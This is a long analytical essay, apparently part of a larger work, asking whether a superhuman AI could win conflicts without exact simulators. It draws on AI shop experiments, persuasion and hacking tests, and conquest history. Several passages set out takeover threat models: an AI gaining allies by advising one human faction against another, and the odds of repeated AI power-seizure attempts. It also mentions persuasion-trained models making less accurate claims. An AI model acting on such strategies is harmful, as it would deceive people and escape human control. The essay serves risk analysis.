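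Andon Labs and Anthropic also let a Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025, and the shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into giving discounts, and it bought metal cubes at their request and sold them for less than it had paid. With newer models and better tools, the shop became mostly profitable later that year. Then journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a version in their newsroom. They persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation. When the developers added an AI chief executive to impose discipline, the journalists forged documents to remove the chief executive from power. The newsroom shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

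The simulated and real shops used different models and tools, so comparing them isn't a clean experiment. Still, customers who wanted to exploit the AI found weaknesses that the simulator could not reveal. The formula in Vending-Bench doesn't produce forged documents, for example. The office shop improved after its first version, which shows that developers can fix such weaknesses once they have seen them, but discovering them took real customers and financial losses.

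### Persuading and bargaining

Language models do better when they are the persuaders. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) ran an online quiz with 1,242 people, some of whom tried to steer others towards particular answers. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned it for succeeding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got people to choose the answer it argued for 7.6 percentage points more often than the human persuaders did, and it outperformed them in steering people towards both right and wrong answers. This is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, although the stakes were small and the human persuaders were not professionals.

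Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Special training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive. One method, which used records of earlier conversations to learn which replies had changed people's minds, made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. So practice with real people helped even in politics, where general-purpose models already did well. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, as has been seen before when models are rewarded for approval.

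In bargaining, more capable models seem to get better terms. Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees, and they made 186 deals. Employees represented by a stronger model got better prices than those with a weaker one, who generally didn't notice they had done worse. But the company guaranteed the exchange, anyone could refuse an offer without losing much, and everyone was trading willingly, whereas a government that suspects a trap can refuse to talk at all.

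### Does practice at one game help elsewhere?

An AI could also practise reasoning about opponents in exact simulators, then use that skill where no exact simulator exists. Bo Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a modest version of this idea in a project called SPIRAL. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by self-play on Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck. The training included no mathematics, yet the model's scores rose by 8.6 per cent on mathematics tests and 8.4 per cent on tests of general reasoning. Self-play helped more than imitating 25,000 games by an expert program. A similar method improved a model already trained to reason by only about 2 per cent.

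Poker may help with algebra because the two share habits of reasoning. Liu and colleagues found the model working through cases and calculating expected values in both. The training may have taught the model these habits, or led it to use habits it had already learned from human text. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) give a reason to suspect the latter. They trained a related Qwen model on mathematics with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Other families of models gained little from random rewards. Part of SPIRAL's improvement could therefore have come from training of almost any kind.

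Skills learned in games also transfer more easily to algebra than to war. Someone who learns to calculate expected values from poker can use the same arithmetic in a proof. In a real conflict, most of the difficulty is in knowing which numbers to use. The language models in Payne's nuclear games can explain bluffing well, but they never made a concession in those games, where conceding might sometimes have served them better.

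### Learning from real experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI should learn mainly by acting in the real world. They reasoned that human text contains only what people already know, and that companies are running out of good text. An AI that learns from its own actions, they argued, can make discoveries and produces more data as it improves. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

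AlphaProof practised with a proof checker, so it supports learning from experience in general more than learning from the real world. For real-world learning, Silver and Sutton proposed agents that work continuously for months or years and take their rewards from measurements. A health assistant could use a person's heart rate and sleep, and a science agent could use the strength of a new material. The user would choose the goal, and the system would learn which combination of measurements served that goal, adjusting it when the user was dissatisfied. Agents could also learn world models from their experience and use them to plan.

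The usual reply is that real feedback is slow and mistakes are costly. Suppose an AI needs 10,000 trials to learn a kind of negotiation, each trial takes a month, and half of them fail at a cost of $10,000 each. One copy of the AI would need 833 years. A thousand copies working at once would need only ten months, but the failures would still cost $50 million. A company might well pay that much to learn how to negotiate contracts.

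Nobody can fight the same war thousands of times for practice. One failure may rule out another attempt, and each attempt changes the next because the other side also learns from it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about self-driving cars, where the stakes are much lower. Silver and Sutton accept that the time it takes to act and see the results limits how fast an AI can learn from the physical world. They count this as a safety advantage because it could naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

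Experience could still be useful in conflicts that consist of many small encounters, where each mistake does little harm. An AI that defends computer networks faces thousands of attacks a day, and an AI that writes propaganda can measure within hours which messages spread.

### Would a few decisive skills be enough?

Perhaps an AI doesn't need to be good at every part of conflict to be dangerous. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* shows Stockfish misjudging a "fortress", a blocked position in which extra pieces are useless. A human can see that the game is a draw, but the engine rates its position as winning until the rule that ends the game after 50 moves without progress comes within range of its search. Stockfish still beats people, so the essay predicts that an AI with gaps of its own will be dangerous too.

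For war, the argument is that hacking or weapons design might decide the outcome, and that an AI can practise both in simulators. If so, the lack of a simulator for diplomacy or public opinion would hardly matter.

Hacking is the best example, since it is the part of modern war most like a game. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Later models are more capable. But the network had no active defenders, so the test measured skill at breaking in more than skill at fighting an opponent.

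A successful cyberattack may not achieve much, either. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Its makers reportedly tested it first on similar machines in Israel, which gave them something close to an exact simulator. But Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and later enriched more uranium than before. A much larger attack, on a country's electricity, communications and banks at the same time, might do damage that is far harder to repair, but its makers would have no copy of the whole country to practise on.

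Weapons design is less like a game. The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without test explosions since 1992, relying heavily on computer simulations, but it can compare those simulations with data from more than 1,000 earlier tests. A new kind of weapon would have no such record, and somebody would also have to build it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them made materials and built factories rather than designing bombs. An AI would need to control a similar industrial effort or persuade people to undertake one.

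Whether a few skills are enough depends on how they combine. Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of taking over its enemies' networks, a 90 per cent chance of producing a new weapon, and a 30 per cent chance of keeping control once people start to resist. If it needs all three, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 24 per cent, and perfecting the first two, which it can practise, would raise this only to 30 per cent. If any one is enough, its chance is above 99 per cent. Even with the world's only nuclear weapons, the United States could not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments across Eastern Europe between 1945 and 1949. But it was unwilling to use the weapons for that purpose, and an AI might not share its reluctance.

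Stockfish's difficulty with fortresses rarely matters because opponents seldom manage to steer a game into one. KataGo's opponents, however, learned to steer games into the ring attack. An AI with superhuman technical skills and poor political judgement would be similarly vulnerable if its enemies had time to find the weakness, so the argument works best for a conflict that ends quickly.

Defenders can use the same simulators. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The systems found 86 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted and correctly repaired 68 per cent. Software companies can also search their code before they release it, which gives defenders a head start if they use it. But repairs help only the people who install them, and many hospitals and power stations run software that nobody has updated for years.

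## Does human dominance show that simulators are unnecessary?

People became the dominant species on Earth without an exact simulator, fixed rules or an agreed score, and some human groups later conquered others without them. Yudkowsky's image of *Australopithecus* fighting *Homo sapiens* relies on this history rather than on chess. The argument is that if people could dominate without these things, an AI could too.

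This reply challenges the strong conclusion, that a superhuman AI would gain no decisive edge in conflict, because people evidently gained such an edge without a simulator. It doesn't affect the weak conclusion, which is about chess as evidence, because the argument from mammoths and Aztecs doesn't rely on chess.

How well the precedent applies to AI depends on what gave people their advantage.

### Clever individuals or accumulated culture?

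The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche*, gives reasoning much of the credit for human dominance. Prey animals evolve speed or armour over many generations, but a hunter can think of a trap in an afternoon and improve it within a lifetime. Pinker argues that hunters do this with mental models of objects, animals and other people, the closest thing early humans had to a simulator. In his example, Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon had dug several holes without finding an armadillo in its burrow. One of them pushed a knotted vine into the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. They laid the vine on the ground to measure where to dig, and found the armadillo on the first attempt.

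In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) agree that people are probably cleverer than chimpanzees, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in a difficult place. People left Africa 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and had settled almost every habitat on land by 5,000 years ago. Boyd and his colleagues argue that people could spread this far because each generation learned from the last and added a little to what it had learned.

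Stranded explorers provide some of the evidence. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. The expedition had a carefully chosen crew, food for three years and an extensive library. Boyd reports in *Culture* that all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for centuries. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903–04. He learned from the local Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

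Franklin's party was large and sick, so ignorance may not be the whole explanation. The Polar Inuit of Greenland are a clearer case. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and the survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They remembered and needed these tools but failed to reinvent them for about 40 years, and their numbers fell. When visiting Inuit brought the tools back in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately and their population grew.

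Comparisons with apes support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68 per cent of the time. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children scored 74 per cent and the apes 33 to 36 per cent.

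Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that such studies compare children raised in Western families with apes raised in institutions. The physical tasks may also be too crude to detect differences in intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) found in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* that 18 monkeys did about as well as the apes, despite having much smaller brains. Toddlers who match chimpanzees also go on to surpass them as adults. The lost kayaks are stronger evidence for culture than the test scores are.

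### What would an AI inherit?

If human dominance came mostly from individual intelligence, an AI much more intelligent than any person might gain a similar advantage directly, but intelligence alone would not be enough if that dominance came mostly from culture. Barak and Edelman favor culture, saying that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later, not because he was cleverer. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, likewise argues that people are powerful largely because they share and accumulate discoveries.

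But a newly built AI would have read much of what people have written down, so it would be closer to Amundsen than to Franklin. Amundsen learned in two winters what the Netsilik had accumulated over centuries.

This comparison has two problems. First, some knowledge is never written down, and a description of a tool may not be enough to make one, as the Polar Inuit found with kayaks. Second, an AI that had only read the human record would know little that people could not look up, whereas wolves and mammoths lacked the enormous stock of knowledge that people had.

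In a model by Boyd and colleagues, copying alone does not make a group better off. Suppose the right hunting method brings 10 units of benefit and working it out takes 4 units of effort, so people who learn for themselves end up with 6. Copying takes no effort, but a copied method may be out of date and bring nothing. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy up-to-date methods and average more than 6, so copying spreads. As more people copy other copiers, the methods they copy are more often out of date, until they work only 60 per cent of the time. Copiers then average 6 too, and the group is no better off than if nobody had copied. Culture helps a group only if it also helps people produce new knowledge, for example by letting them start from a decent bow and improve it.

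The human record describes conflicts among people, so some of it would be out of date in a conflict between people and an AI. To gain an advantage, an AI would have to add new knowledge faster than people did. It might well do so, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model and train the next version on what all of them learned, while a Netsilik hunter could teach only a few children. The cultural view therefore gives more reason to fear a large population of AIs that learn from one another than a single brilliant AI.

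Pinker's point about speed also matters here. People have done best against large animals, which evolve slowly. Malaria parasites have no intelligence, but they evolve resistance to new drugs within years and still kill about 600,000 people annually. People could respond to an AI within days or months, far faster than any animal can evolve, but that may still be too slow if the AI could act within minutes.

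### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Human conquests are a closer comparison, because both sides could think, talk and learn. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, used three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) to argue that a small force with a moderate advantage can sometimes conquer a huge region quickly. He concluded that an AI might not need godlike technology to take over.

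| Leader | Target | European soldiers | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | Aztec empire, several million people | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the final siege | 80,000–200,000 local warriors at the siege, smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | Inca empire, larger than the Aztec | 168 at first | Local allies, civil war, an epidemic |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Ports around the Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 | Local allies, somewhat better ships and cannon |

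At the final siege of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of Cortés's army. The defenders had at least 80,000 warriors. Under Lanchester's square law, 1,000 Spaniards fighting alone would each have had to be 80², or 6,400, times as effective as an Aztec warrior to fight to a draw. Steel armour and horses gave the Spaniards a big advantage, but not a 6,400-fold one.

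The historian Matthew Restall makes local allies central to his account of the conquest in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). The peoples of Mexico were divided. The Tlaxcalans, for example, had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and had their own reasons for using the Spaniards against them. Restall also argues that Cortés was less original than he is in legend, because recruiting allies, finding interpreters and seizing the local ruler were already standard practice among Spanish conquerors.

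Kokotajlo agrees in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that allies were crucial. He describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process in which each victory attracts allies for the next. An AI could begin the same way, by advising one human faction against another.

Disease is harder to assess, and some critics of the essay think it was the main cause of the Spanish victories. Smallpox killed a large share of Mexico's population, but it arrived in 1520, after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, and it also struck his allies. Kokotajlo argues that disease mattered mainly because it caused chaos that the Spaniards could exploit. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and helped start the civil war before Pizarro arrived. The best reason to doubt that disease explains everything is that it played no such part in Afonso's campaigns.

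Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to technology and cunning, and the cunning to experience. Cortés had spent 15 years in the Caribbean and had taken part in the conquest of Cuba. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and had already led two expeditions towards Peru that turned back. The Portuguese had been capturing African ports since 1415. This fits the simulator objection quite well. The conquerors had no simulator, but they had decades of practice at smaller conquests, and their opponents had never met anything like them. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same benefits as experience. That may be right, but the conquistadors are not evidence for it, because they are not generally thought to have been more intelligent than the Aztecs.

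An AI would have one advantage over Cortés, because it would know far more about people than he knew about the Aztecs. But people would know more about AI than the Aztecs knew about Spaniards, having used it for years and read many stories about it seizing power.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies choosing only convenient cases. He started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that the same period would contain a similar conqueror, and found Afonso after a short search. This supports him, but a search for conquerors will find people who succeeded. In his later talk, he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died.

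Some expeditions failed badly. In 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Maya warriors in Yucatán killed about half of the 110 men under Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, who died of his wounds soon afterwards. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who defeated him with a smaller force. Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto's expedition took more than 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States between 1539 and 1543. He and about half of his men died, and they conquered nothing. Even Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513, so Portugal never fully closed the Red Sea to its rivals.

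These failures make the successes less surprising. Suppose an expedition starts with 500 men and doubles its strength with each victory. After eight victories in a row, it would have 128,000 men. If it has a 70 per cent chance of winning each time, about one expedition in 17 will get that far, and most readers will hear only about that one. The failures don't show that the successes were luck, however. Florida had no emperor to kidnap and no tribute system to take over, so an empire may have been easier to conquer than a region with many independent chiefs.

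### Do some generals beat the odds?

If skill at command makes a large difference, an AI might gain a lot by being better at it than any person. According to a well-known story, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked an American general how many generals were great. The general said about three in a hundred, and defined a great general as one who had won five major battles in a row. Fermi pointed out that if every battle were a coin toss, one general in 32 would win five in a row by luck.

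In 2017 the analyst Ethan Arsht tried to separate generals' skill from luck and resources, using Wikipedia's records of 3,580 battles. For each battle, he estimated the probability p that an average general with the same numerical advantage or disadvantage would have won. A general's rating is the sum, over all his battles, of the result minus p, where a win counts as 1 and a defeat as 0. Winning a battle with p = 0.4 therefore adds 0.6 to the rating, and losing it subtracts 0.4. Napoleon's rating of 16.7 was by far the highest. He won 38 of his 43 battles, and by Arsht's estimates an average general would have won about 21.

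Coin tosses can't explain Napoleon's record. The chance of at least 38 wins in 43 tosses is about one in 8 million, and Arsht rated only 6,619 generals. But he adjusted mainly for the number of troops, not their quality. If the French army was good enough to give any competent general a 75 per cent chance in each battle, the probability of at least 38 wins would be about one in 39. Commanders can also avoid battles they expect to lose, and those who are defeated often don't get another army, so the commanders with long records are mostly winners.

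Some generals probably are better than others, but these figures can't show by how much. Barak and Edelman find little evidence that leadership talent can be measured, or transferred between settings, as well as chess talent can. The rating is also limited because it counts battles and not wars. Napoleon, for example, won 38 battles but died a prisoner on Saint Helena.

Napoleon's early career is better evidence for the reply. He had seen little fighting before the siege of Toulon in 1793, yet less than three years later he was defeating Austrian armies in Italy. He had learned what he knew by then from books, training and a handful of real engagements.

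### What people had instead of a simulator

Generals can also practise in their heads. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, describes how experts imagine the results of an action and notice when events differ from what they expected. A fire lieutenant once ordered a crew out of a house because a kitchen fire was too hot, too quiet and barely affected by water. Moments later the floor collapsed into the basement. The main fire was burning there, and the lieutenant had not known the house had a basement.

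But imagination has to be trained on real results. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list of occupations in which experts perform well or badly. On that list, chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters perform well, while intelligence analysts, court judges and stockbrokers perform badly. The first group gets quick, clear feedback. A wartime leader's work looks much more like an intelligence analyst's than a test pilot's.

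People also have other ways to practise outside the real situation. Boyd and colleagues note that children in many societies play with toy versions of adult tools. Soldiers drill until they can load a weapon under fire, and officers take part in staff exercises, which have helped armies prepare even when the exercises' predictions were poor. All of these are imperfect simulators, so human success is evidence that an AI could manage without an exact simulator, but not that it could manage with none at all.

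Evolution also gave people a head start by shaping the human brain through an immense number of real lives and deaths. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, or more than 2,600 for every game of chess AlphaZero played in training. Evolution had already been shaping their ancestors' brains for hundreds of millions of years. An AI trained on human writing gets some of this benefit, because evolved brains produced that writing, but it may miss abilities that people use without putting them into words.

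Human history therefore shows that dominance doesn't require an exact simulator, fixed rules or an agreed score. Part of the objection still stands, though, because people were slow and could recover from their mistakes. They needed tens of thousands of years to spread across the world, and each mistake usually harmed only one group. Franklin's men died without endangering anyone else, and Spain could still send other expeditions after losing de Soto. An AI that tried to seize power and failed might not get another chance.

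There might be many AIs, however, and people would have to stop every attempt. If 50 independent attempts each had a 2 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 64 per cent. If people learned enough from each failure to halve the chance of the next attempt, that probability would stay below 4 per cent, however many attempts followed. But they would have to learn in time, and the Incas did not. Four years after Pizarro captured their emperor, the Incas had learned how to fight the Spaniards, and an army under Manco Inca wiped out four columns of reinforcements. By then Pizarro's men held the capital, Cuzco, and Manco could not take it back.
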